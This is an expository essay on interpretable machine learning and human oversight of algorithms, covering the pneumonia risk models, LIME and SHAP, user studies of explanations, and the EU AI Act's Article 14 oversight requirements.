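In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model in log-odds. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.)

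The project was also trying a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, including the one about asthma. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and these patients had survived because they were admitted. If hospitals had used a model with this rule to decide whom to admit, similar patients could have been sent home.

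The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the neural networks certainly had too. They knew how to repair that fault, for example by removing the asthma feature, but they shelved the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could change.

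Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained the GA2M on one of the old data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, reports that it was as accurate as the best of the 1990s networks. So on this problem the hospital would have lost no accuracy by using a model it could read.

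The GA2M had also learned the asthma pattern, and its graph showed this plainly, but this is weak evidence for readable models because the researchers knew where to look. Better evidence comes from two other graphs, which showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was again the cause, and nobody in the 1990s project had recognised either pattern. But that project had chosen logistic regression because people could read it, so a readable model lets people notice a fault without ensuring that they will.

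### Editing the asthma term

A doctor can repair the GA2M by deleting the asthma term, which raises the total for the imaginary patient above from −1.7 to −1.3 and the patient's risk from 15 to 21 per cent. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push the model's predictions up or down overall. Alternatively, the doctor can redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. If she sets the term to +0.3, the patient's total becomes −1.0 and the risk 27 per cent.

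Deleting the asthma term is the cautious choice, but it treats asthma as irrelevant, when an asthmatic sent home is in much more danger than other patients. Redrawing the term requires an estimate of how much asthma raises the risk. The doctor has to use her judgement for this, because too few asthmatics went without intensive treatment to calculate it from the data. If the patient also has chronic lung disease, the term for that disease will keep lowering the patient's score until somebody edits it too.

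Weld and Bansal suggest adding a feature that records whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist. After retraining, asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk, as it should. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be a mistake, since the new model could learn the same pattern for lung disease, where it would be harder to spot.

An expert can also "correct" a pattern that is real. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the first jump is related to retirement and the second to doctors treating very old patients differently, but they can't rule out chance. They also warn against reading any of the model's graphs as causal. An expert who smoothed out both jumps because they looked odd might make the model worse.

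### LIME and its limits

Readable models have performed much worse than neural networks on text, sound and images, which have millions of features. Weld and Bansal therefore accept that people will often have to understand a complex model through a simpler one. Their example is LIME, the technique from the first section, which Ribeiro and Singh (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME fits a simple model to altered copies of a case. The developer first chooses which features the explanation may mention. For a photograph, these might be patches of the image cut out by a standard program, and LIME makes its copies by changing the colour of some patches. The developer also chooses the type of simple model, such as a weighted sum with only a few terms.

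The stand-in is meant to be accurate only near the case in question, which limits the what-if questions it can be used to answer. Suppose the roofer's stand-in gives him 2 points for every $500 he pays off on his credit card. The officer works out that paying off $2,500 would earn him 10 points and lift him from 41 to 51, just enough to pass. But the real credit model might give no points for repayments beyond the first $1,000. The stand-in would then be accurate for small repayments but badly wrong for this one, and the roofer would pay off the full $2,500, score only 45 and be refused again.

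LIME alters the copies at random, so a second run could list different reasons for the same refusal. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this random sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME.

LIME has no formal guarantee, but Weld and Bansal report studies in which its explanations helped people identify which of several classifiers would do best on new data. Those people had time to compare models, whereas the loan officer has one model and one applicant to consider.

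### Easy to follow or faithful

Some researchers assign explicit weights to comprehensibility and fidelity, then use an algorithm to search for the best compromise between them, such as a short set of if-then rules that covers most of what the model does.

Weld and Bansal cite Tania Lombrozo's finding that people prefer an explanation with one cause to one with two, even when the second is more probable. They also cite Derek Koehler, who found that giving people an explanation for a claim makes them think the claim is more likely to be true. A designer who keeps whichever explanations users like best will therefore end up with simple and persuasive ones, whether or not they are faithful. Weld and Bansal ask whether an explanation system should exploit these weaknesses or protect people from them, and leave the question open. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would do without stand-in models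 altogether.

### What words the explanation may use

LIME's explanations depend heavily on which features the developer chooses. An explanation of an image classifier can't be about individual pixels, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Patches of the image are better, but the program that cuts them out doesn't use any information about how the classifier works, so the real reason for a classification may not match any patch.

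Researchers with access to a classifier's internals have more ways to explain it. One group trained a bird classifier together with a program that writes captions, so that the network's internal quantities would correspond to things people have words for. The system could then generate an explanation, for example that a bird was a Laysan albatross because it had a hooked yellow beak, white neck and black back. But these explanations sometimes mentioned details that weren't in the picture, and some features a network relies on, such as a texture, may have no good name.

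The vocabulary of even a readable model can mislead people. The pneumonia data listed a heart rate of 0 for 91 per cent of patients, which meant that nobody had measured the rate or that staff had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A nurse who asked about the risk at 80 beats a minute could still read an answer off the curve, but no data would support it.

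### Corrections that don't carry back

Editing a GA2M directly changes the model that makes the decisions, but when someone edits a simple approximation of a complex model, somebody still has to work out how to change the complex model to match. Weld and Bansal doubt that there is a general method for doing this, because many different complex models can share the same approximation. A correction to the approximation therefore doesn't determine which of the complex model's millions of internal numbers to change, or by how much. They think methods may exist for particular types of model.

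In the earlier version of the bank's story, the screen listed the roofer's short time at his address as the reason for his low score, but the credit model had actually used the age of his oldest account. Even if the officer could strike out "time at address" in the explanation, her correction would change nothing in the credit model, and the next applicant who had just moved house would get the same low score.

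### An explanation that people can question

Weld and Bansal recognize that their approach raises the question of how anyone can trust a stand-in not to hide something important. They propose letting people question it until they are satisfied. As Weld told Davey, every explanation rests on simplifying assumptions, and different audiences want different levels of detail. A designer who can't choose the right level in advance can at least let people ask for more.

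They list seven kinds of follow-up. The right-hand column gives a version of each for the loan officer.

| Follow-up | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Change the foil | Why 41, when the plumber got 55? |
| Ask for more detail, perhaps about one group | How does the model treat seasonal workers? |
| Ask what the decision rests on | Which past loans influenced this score most? |
| Ask for the smallest change that matters | What is the least he could do to reach 50? |
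| Change the vocabulary | Use "seasonal trade" in the explanation |
| Alter the case | Spread his income over twelve equal months and score him again |
| Adjust the model | Stop quiet winters from lowering roofers' scores |

To show how these fit together, Weld and Bansal describe someone testing a neural network that distinguishes dogs from fish. The network correctly labels a picture as a fish. She asks why, and the LIME explanation makes her worry that the network is relying on the background more than on the fish. She then asks for the training images that most influenced the decision. These contain sea anemones, which supports her suspicion, but the network also seems to be recognising a clownfish. Finally, she removes the background from her picture, resubmits it and checks the new explanation.

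Her last move is the strongest because the new output comes from the network itself, not a simplified stand-in. The loan officer could do the same with the roofer's income and get the true answer to her original question. But by Weld and Bansal's criterion she would not yet understand the model, because she would have observed the effect of a change without showing that she could predict it.

The dialogue also makes the method look slightly better than it may be, because the person in it suspects the right thing, asks for the right evidence and recognises a conclusive test. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary users do the same.

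### What happened when people tried it

By 2025 developers could connect a language model to a set of explanation tools and let people type their questions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested something close to Weld and Bansal's proposal on loan decisions. Their 306 participants each judged ten applicants, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got the advice with no explanation. The others could ask which features mattered most, what minimum change would reverse the advice, and what the AI would advise for an altered applicant. Some asked through a dashboard, some through a chat with fixed buttons, and some by typing to a language model.

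The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their answer 57 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those using the dashboard and 11 per cent for those using the language model. People using the basic button chat switched to correct advice more often than those without explanations, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Accuracy ranged from 62 to 67 per cent across the groups, with no significant differences, and every group did worse than the AI alone. The language-model group took 62 minutes, compared with 22 for the group without explanations.

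Each participant saw ten applicants and only about three wrong recommendations, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the drop from 57% to 11% is too large for that imprecision to explain. The hypothesis test didn't support the abstract's claim that chat gave people a better understanding than the dashboard, and the language-model group did worst at naming the features that mattered to the AI. Naming features doesn't test the what-if criterion anyway, because someone can know that income matters without knowing how an extra $1,000 would affect the recommendation.

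Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, combined chat with a readable model of the GA2M family that forecast bicycle rentals. They deliberately trained the model on too little data, so that some of its curves were implausible, such as one that predicted more rentals in high winds. About half of the 42 participants could question a language model about the curves, and the rest had a fixed page of questions and answers. Both groups made better forecasts than the GA2M model, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with the model's 121. Chat made no measurable difference. When participants were asked to identify where the model went wrong, the chat group got 34 per cent right and the other group 31 per cent, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing.

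These are preliminary results from a small study. Participants had also practised with feedback on the true rentals, so they may have learned to forecast without learning much about the model. Still, two-thirds of the answers about the model's faults were wrong, even though most people know that few cyclists go out in a gale.

Chat may add so little partly because people don't chat for long. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), participants could question a language model about computer-generated plans, a use that Weld and Bansal had also foreseen. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer, but a minority ran much longer, so the average was 4.3 turns. Many people will stop early if they are allowed to stop as soon as they are satisfied.

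Another reason is that people misread the first explanation and then carry the mistake into the conversation. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without AI training about an applicant for a higher credit limit. Shown how much each feature had raised or lowered his score, all nine read the ranking correctly. Four then used it to answer a what-if question, though the ranking doesn't contain the answer. One reasoned that because three features had lowered the applicant's score, their values must be low and he should increase them. That doesn't follow, because fifteen months at an address may lower a score just as much as fourteen. The loan officer could easily make the same error with the three reasons on the screen.

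An ordinary chat assistant, which answered each question with a suitable explanation, often failed to correct such mistakes. So Xuan and colleagues built another that first tells people why the explanation in front of them can't answer their question, and then shows them one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who afterwards answered questions about new applicants without help. Some of the questions couldn't be answered from the explanation shown, so the right response was "cannot tell". Among people who saw only a chart of each feature's contribution, 29 per cent of responses to these questions were right, compared with 66 per cent among those who had the new assistant. For a curve showing how one applicant's score changes with one feature, the figures were 16 and 61 per cent.

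People also got better at the questions that the explanation did answer, so the assistant hadn't simply taught them to say "cannot tell" more often. This is the most encouraging result for Weld and Bansal's idea so far, but it concerns whether people understand an explanation, not whether they catch a wrong score. Weld and Raymond Fok later argued that explanations seldom improve decisions unless they help people check the answer.

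Researchers have also begun to apply the what-if criterion to language models' explanations of their own behavior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does so with 28 student volunteers. The other half of the criterion, the ability to change how the model responds, has had much less attention. In the bicycle study, participants who noticed the error about high winds could correct their own forecasts, but the model's curve stayed the same, even though people can edit this type of model by redrawing a line.

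## Vaughan and Wallach's case for starting with the people who need to understand

Weld and Bansal offer one criterion for everybody: a model is intelligible to the extent that a person can predict the effect of a change. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, both at Microsoft Research, doubt that any single criterion will do. They think a system is intelligible only to certain people for a certain purpose, so nobody can tell whether it is intelligible by examining the system alone.

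### Turning "intelligible" into a prediction

Vaughan and Wallach criticize researchers for tending to rely on their own sense that a model looks easy to follow. They argue that anyone who calls a system intelligible has to say who needs to understand it and what those people are trying to do, and then run an experiment that could prove the claim wrong. If a bank's system gives loan officers a score and three reasons for each refusal, the claim might be that officers who see the reasons will reverse more wrong refusals than officers who see only the score, without reversing more correct ones.

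In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) similarly argue that nobody can adjust or measure interpretability directly. A designer can adjust how many facts a model uses, or whether the screen shows its formula. A researcher can measure whether people can guess the model's output, follow it when it is right, or correct it when it is wrong. The same adjustment may help people guess the output but make them worse at correcting it, so researchers need to test each effect separately.

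Psychology can't replace these tests. Tim Miller's work on how people explain things to each other gives designers good ideas, but Wortman Vaughan and Wallach don't think it can show whether a particular group will succeed with a particular screen.

### What three people want from one credit model

The bank's developer wants to find and fix faults, so she needs to see patterns across many applicants, as the pneumonia researchers did when they read the rule about asthma.

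A roofer who wants a loan most needs to know what he could change to get one, for example that he would be approved if he asked for $14,000. That answer is much less useful to the AI system's developer, because it concerns only one applicant.

A regulator wants to know whether the bank is obeying the law. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach mention European plans to make search companies explain how they rank sites, so that they could show they weren't favouring their own services. A what-if answer about one site would hardly show whether a company was doing this across its rankings.

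Different people can therefore need different tools for the same kind of model. Researchers had already built software that lets experts inspect and edit the curves of a generalized additive model. *GAM Coach* (2023) is a tool for the people such a model affects, who usually know less than the experts about both machine learning and the subject being modelled.

Some of these goals conflict. An analytics lead at a tax agency chose simpler models partly because of pressure to show customers the logic. A company that wants to win over a customer will prefer explanations that raise trust, but an overseer sometimes needs an explanation that lowers it. Vaughan and Wallach also describe a system whose rating of a teacher changed dramatically from one year to the next. The system used only students' test scores, and an explanation that made this clear would have given the school a good reason to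 trust it less.

### Knowing how to use a system and knowing how it works

Wortman Vaughan and Wallach borrow a distinction between two kinds of mental model from Todd Kulesza and colleagues. Someone with a functional model knows how to use a system but not necessarily how it works, which is what a structural model captures. The loan officer's belief that the score is harsh on the self-employed is functional. Her understanding would be structural if she knew that the scoring model deducts points for irregular income and has no information about the applicant's trade.

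Vaughan and Wallach leave open who needs a functional mental model and who needs a structural one. A functional model is probably enough for an overseer as long as new cases resemble the ones she has already seen. It is inadequate for unusual cases, because her experience doesn't cover them. She then needs at least some structural knowledge, mainly of what information the AI system uses and what it leaves out, but she doesn't need the details of its training.

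The apartment experiments suggest that if the bank put the formula on her screen, it could make her worse at her job.

### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and asked them to price apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum like the one in the first section. Some people saw a version that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half the people shown each version saw the formula and half saw only its output, which made four groups in a 2×2 design. Everyone saw the same apartments, and for all but one apartment the model gave the same price in every group, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

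In the basic version, people guessed the model's prediction, saw it and then gave their own price. Those who saw the two-fact formula were clearly the best at guessing the prediction. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact version without a formula. On average, people would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

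The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. A sensible person would adjust that prediction down substantially, but people who saw the formula adjusted it less than those who didn't.

The table gives the results for this apartment in each version of the experiment. The last column is the gap, in standard deviations, between people who saw the formula and people who didn't, calculated from the published test statistics. A positive number means the formula made people stay closer to the model's bad price.

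| Version | People compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the country | 598 | 0.34 |
| People price every apartment themselves before they see the model | 802 | about 0 |
| No guessing of the model's answer, two-fact model only | 397 | 0.37 |
| The same, with a warning that the layout is unusual | 403 | about 0 |

These effects are small to moderate. If people's answers followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.37 would mean that 64 per cent of those who saw the formula stayed closer to the model than the average person who didn't. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

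This is awkward for Weld and Bansal. Anyone who can see that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom can say exactly how another bathroom would change the predicted price, but the people who could answer that what-if question most easily were worse at noticing that the answer was absurd.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. That would explain why the warning removed the harm. But it is a slightly strange explanation for the version with only two facts, because that formula is very short. Perhaps people found the price easier to accept when they could see how it was calculated. The researchers had raised this possibility before the experiment, and a warning would help in that case too.

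Either way, the results suggest two simple remedies. The bank could ask the officer for her own view before showing her the score, and it could flag unusual applications. Flagging is harder than it sounds, because the researchers knew which apartments were unusual only because they had chosen them. A bank would need a second program to detect unusual applicants, and that program would also make mistakes.

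The formula did help one group, the researchers. They noticed the large weight on bathrooms and used it to work out where the model would fail. They were looking for failures in advance and had time to do so. So structural knowledge may be more useful to someone who tests a system before the bank adopts it than to someone who handles forty cases a day.

The participants were lay people paid a couple of dollars to estimate apartment prices. An experienced estate agent might well have noticed the third bathroom with or without a formula.

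### Data scientists and their charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether people who know machine learning do better, with two tools that data scientists use to check models. One plots the curves of a generalized additive model. The other is SHAP, a post-hoc technique that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs.

SHAP borrows its method from game theory, where it divides winnings among players who contributed different amounts. Suppose the credit model used only two facts and its average score was 60. Given only that the roofer's income is irregular, the best guess at his score would be 52. Given only that his credit card is close to its limit, it would be 55. With both facts, his score is 41. Irregular income lowers his score by 8 points if it is considered first (60 to 52) and by 14 if it is considered second (55 to 41). SHAP averages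 the two orders and attributes 11 points to income. The card lowers his score by 5 or 11 points, so its share is 8. The two shares add up to the 19 points between his score and the average.

With thirty facts there are too many orders to try, so the software takes shortcuts. The resulting list doesn't tell the officer what the roofer would score if the same income arrived in equal monthly amounts. The 11 points measure the difference between knowing about his income pattern and not knowing about it.

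Kaur and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model trained on 1994 American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. They had planted problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. For example, they changed the recorded age of some high earners to 38, so the model predicted a sudden jump in income at that age. Each person had one of the two tools, and the questions pointed them towards the relevant charts.

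On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten saw that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but only four questioned the jump at 38. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

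A survey of 197 data scientists then tested how well they could read the charts. Only 5.6 per cent accurately described what the scores meant in a chart explaining a single prediction, and only 1.9 per cent in a chart of the whole model. Data scientists who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, which supports the case for readable models.

The researchers had rearranged the chart labels for about half of the participants, so that the facts that mattered least appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, so they weren't ignoring the charts completely. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of people leaned towards using the model.

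People with more experience of machine learning were a little less confident in the model. The correlation was −0.27, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

These data scientists knew machine learning, but most had never worked with this data, whereas the loan officer knows lending and has probably never heard of SHAP. She might have questioned the idea that people suddenly earn more at 38, but somebody would first have had to explain the chart to her.

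### A stated accuracy and an observed one

Most overseers never see a chart of the model, but they may see its accuracy score. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how such a score affects people's trust in a model.

In their main experiment, 1,994 people recruited online read descriptions of forty real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw the model's prediction and could change their own. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others heard that it had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, everyone learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80 per cent.

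Yin and colleagues counted how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. The model's stated accuracy had a modest effect, accounting for 6.1 per cent of the variation in switching before the halfway point and 1.4 per cent afterwards, once people had seen the model at work. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

Another 757 people saw a model that was right either 55 or 100 per cent of the time in the first half of the experiment. Among those who saw the poor performance, a stated accuracy of 60 rather than 90 per cent no longer made a detectable difference to trust. In a further experiment with 1,042 people, the observed accuracy affected trust whatever the stated accuracy was. The stated figures in that experiment were further apart, at 50 and 90 per cent, and still had some effect after a poor performance.

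People seem to have compared the model with themselves and trusted it more if it had done better than they had. Only 3.4 per cent of the people in the main experiment matched or beat the model in the first half, so nearly all of them had reason to trust it more.

The loan officer can't make this comparison. She seldom learns whether a refusal was a mistake, so she has few observed results to compare with the accuracy figure in the vendor's brochure. Even twenty known outcomes wouldn't tell her much, because a model that is right 80 per cent of the time in the long run will get 14 or fewer out of 20 right about one time in five.

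The experiments measured how often people went along with the model, right or wrong, which is not the same as appropriate reliance.

### Datasets, metrics and errors

Those results support a second claim by Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, that people often need to understand other parts of a system more than they need to understand the model. A model learns whatever is in its data, and someone who reads about the data can sometimes find a problem before anyone trains a model on it.

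Vaughan and Wallach, with Timnit Gebru and other colleagues, proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components. It describes the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, possible uses and distribution, and names whoever maintains it. A datasheet for the bank's records might state that they cover only applicants who received a loan, and that nobody recorded who does seasonal work. The officer could understand both facts without knowing any machine learning, and the second would answer her original question about whether the model already allows for seasonal work.

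Datasheets are mainly for people who create datasets or build models with them. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach say that a customer deciding whether to buy a system may get more from a short account of what it can and can't do, and that researchers still need to find out which documents help which readers. Datasheets are also hard to write. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, report that people who had to document a dataset were unsure how much detail to give and whom they were writing for, and that some were unsure what counted as a dataset.

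Errors need the same attention, because a model with good overall accuracy can still work badly for one group. Suppose the credit model is right for 85 per cent of applicants overall but only 60 per cent of seasonal workers, who make up one applicant in twenty. It would then be right for about 86 per cent of everyone else, so the seasonal workers would lower the overall figure by only about one percentage point. Researchers who broke down the errors of a commercial program that predicts people's gender from photographs found that it did especially badly on women with short hair who weren't smiling or wearing make-up. For an overseer, a list of the cases where the model tends to fail may be the most useful of these options, since it shows her when to pay attention.

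### Extending the agenda to language models

All of these studies used models that do one job. A large language model can do thousands, and even its developers can't fully predict which. Liao and Vaughan consider what is left of the agenda in that case. (Vaughan is the same researcher.)

Vaughan and Wallach's most useful step is to separate the base model from the adapted model and the application. One company trains a general model, another may adapt it to financial documents, and the bank then builds it into the agent the officer uses. An evaluation of the base model may reveal little about how the agent handles tax records. If the developer updates the base model, the agent's behaviour may change, and the mental model the officer built over several hundred cases could suddenly be out of date.

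Language models also increase the range of people who need to understand an AI system. These may include employees who write instructions for the model full-time, people who read an article without knowing that a model helped write it, and people the article is about.

Liao and Vaughan review four ways of helping the people who need to understand a model, all of which are harder with large language models: documentation, published evaluations, explanations and statements of uncertainty. The people who write a model's documentation can't foresee every use, so Liao and Vaughan want users to be able to try the model on their own material. Test suites with hundreds of tasks may help researchers track progress, but someone with one task in mind may not learn much from them. As for explanations, people who used a model to write code mainly wanted to know how to word their next request, and cared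 less about why the model had produced the last answer.

Uncertainty gives the clearest example of why the user's goal matters. A language model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word it produces. Highlighting the improbable ones is an unreliable warning, because a word can be improbable just because there were several good ways to say the same thing. Vaughan and other colleagues compared two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers using a code-completion tool. Highlighting improbable code did little good. Highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit, which a separate model predicted from records of past edits, helped them work more efficiently, and they preferred it. The study was small and exploratory, and it measured efficiency more than the ability to catch errors.

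In their roadmap, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach also asked for explanations that people could question and that suited the person asking. The later experiments on conversation, described in the previous section, tested versions of this idea. Xuan and colleagues' assistant improved people's understanding, but He and colleagues' assistant led people to accept more bad advice. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach could fairly reply that helping people understand an explanation and helping them reject bad advice were always separate hypotheses.

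### Whether this can work for a billion users

An obvious objection is that the method is too slow. Researchers can interview a bank's loan officers and test a screen on them, but a general-purpose chatbot may have a billion users, and one of them may ask it for a poem, a tax calculation and a diagnosis. Researchers can't run an experiment for every combination of user and purpose.

One answer is that people's needs vary less than people do. Vaughan's slides, *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, contain a grid of four groups, such as regulators and lay people, against six goals, such as debugging a model or assessing bias, which makes only 24 combinations. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, think that job titles are too crude, since a doctor and a patient may both count as "users". They instead describe people by three kinds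 of knowledge: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. A person may have each kind about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting. A nurse and a loan officer have similar profiles on this scheme because both know a lot about their own field and little about machine learning, so a screen that works for one is a reasonable first guess for the other.

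It is only a guess, though. In the apartment experiments, the harm from showing participants the formula disappeared when they first priced the apartments themselves. The task was the same and the participants came from the same website. If such a small change can reverse a practical recommendation, results from nurses are weak evidence about loan officers. This supports Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's insistence on testing, but it also strengthens the objection, because designers can't borrow many results from each other.

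A better answer is to test applications and leave the base model to its developer. The bank knows who will use its agent and for what. It could take fifty old loans with known outcomes, plant some errors in the agent's work, and see which of two screens helps its officers find more of the errors. That might take a few days, a small effort compared with the harm from a year of bad decisions. At the other extreme, Liao and Vaughan point out that someone who wants a poem for fun may need very little transparency.

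That leaves people who use a general chatbot for something serious, such as a carer at home who asks it about a dose of medicine. No employer has tested the chatbot for that use, and she is its only overseer. She could try it on questions whose answers she already knows, but she would learn little about its accuracy from a handful of trials. Liao and Vaughan also warn that transparency can shift responsibility onto users, and that the burden may be heaviest for people who lack the training to understand what they are shown.

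## The case against relying on a human overseer

Shneiderman, Weld and Bansal, and Wortman Vaughan and Wallach disagree about what an overseer needs, but they all assume somebody with the right controls, answers or training could do the job. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks the evidence is against that assumption. He also thinks a rule requiring oversight can do harm when the oversight doesn't work, because the rule makes a bad system look safe.

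### Forty-one policies and one assumption

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Others let an algorithm advise as long as an official is free to depart from its advice. The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that the official understands the algorithm, can override it and doesn't rely on it too heavily.

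Green argues that none of these works. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the system recommends. Discretion helps only if people overrule the algorithm in the right cases, and the research Green reviews suggests that they often choose the wrong ones. Judges who could overrule a risk score sometimes did so in ways that were harsher on Black defendants. Meaningful involvement fails because people tend to defer to automated advice even after training, and because explanations can raise their trust without helping them spot errors. The loan and apartment experiments described earlier fit the claim about explanations.

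Overseers are also short of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's remarks to the Financial Times about Gmail's spam protection. Green pointed out that the people who review its decisions have many cases and a tight schedule.

The second flaw follows from the first. Officials who believe that a person will catch an algorithm's mistakes may adopt one they would otherwise have rejected. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the method behind it was secret, partly because the judge would still make the decision. The court also required written warnings about the score's limits, but these gave judges no way to find out whether the score was wrong about a particular defendant.

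Human oversight can reduce an algorithm's errors and still leave people worse off. In a hypothetical benefits office, caseworkers working alone get 10 of every 100 decisions wrong. An algorithm would get 18 wrong, or 14 with a caseworker checking its output. Someone evaluating only the checking would call it a success because it removes four errors. But if the council bought the algorithm only because a person would check it, the promise of oversight has led to four more errors per 100 decisions than caseworkers would make alone.

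The argument holds only if the algorithm is worse than what it replaces and the council would not have bought it without the promise of oversight. If the algorithm got only 6 wrong, the council would have been right to buy it, whatever the checking added. Councils seldom record what they would have done without the promise of oversight, so it is hard to find out how often that promise changes their decision. Green therefore has stronger evidence for the first flaw than for the second.

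### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but when an automated system fails, the operator can end up protecting the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame, even though they may have had little control over what happened.

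One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators believed it had closed and acted accordingly. Many early accounts attributed the accident to operator error, although the panel had not made the valve's actual position intelligible to the operators.

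The loan officer is in a similar position. Suppose an audit finds that the bank has wrongly refused hundreds of seasonal workers. The vendor cites its contract, which gives the lender the final decision, and the bank points to the officer's initials on each refusal. She had the authority to overrule every refusal, but she saw forty cases a day, and nothing on her screen showed that the model was treating seasonal workers as failing businesses.

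Operators are sometimes partly at fault. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that the software wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. A reasonable test is whether most competent people in the same seat, with the same information and time, would have prevented the harm. If not, blaming the operator won't prevent the next accident.

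### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring and recruitment. It presents oversight as a last safeguard against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include risk management, data governance, record keeping and accuracy.

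*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission and the law firm activeMind.legal, lists five abilities that overseers should have. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the loan officer.

| Ability | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows the model has no data on seasonal work, and notices if it starts refusing more roofers |
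| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | She remembers that a score on a screen can look more certain than it is |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a 41 means, and what the three reasons can't tell her |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She approves the roofer's loan anyway |
| Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar | She suspends the scoring, and colleagues assess the waiting applications by hand |

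A bank can grant her the last two, which are powers, by changing its software and rules, but the first three are states of mind and much harder to supply. Few of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey could say what the scores in an explanation chart meant, so it is optimistic to expect a loan officer to interpret such explanations correctly.

The wording also gives the companies a lot of discretion. The provider, the company that builds the system, has to supply it in a form that enables overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". The deployer, here the bank, has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to show that the overseers catch errors. An inspector could work through a checklist, which is cheap but may reveal little, or demand an experiment, which costs more and would have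 to be repeated when the system or the job changed.

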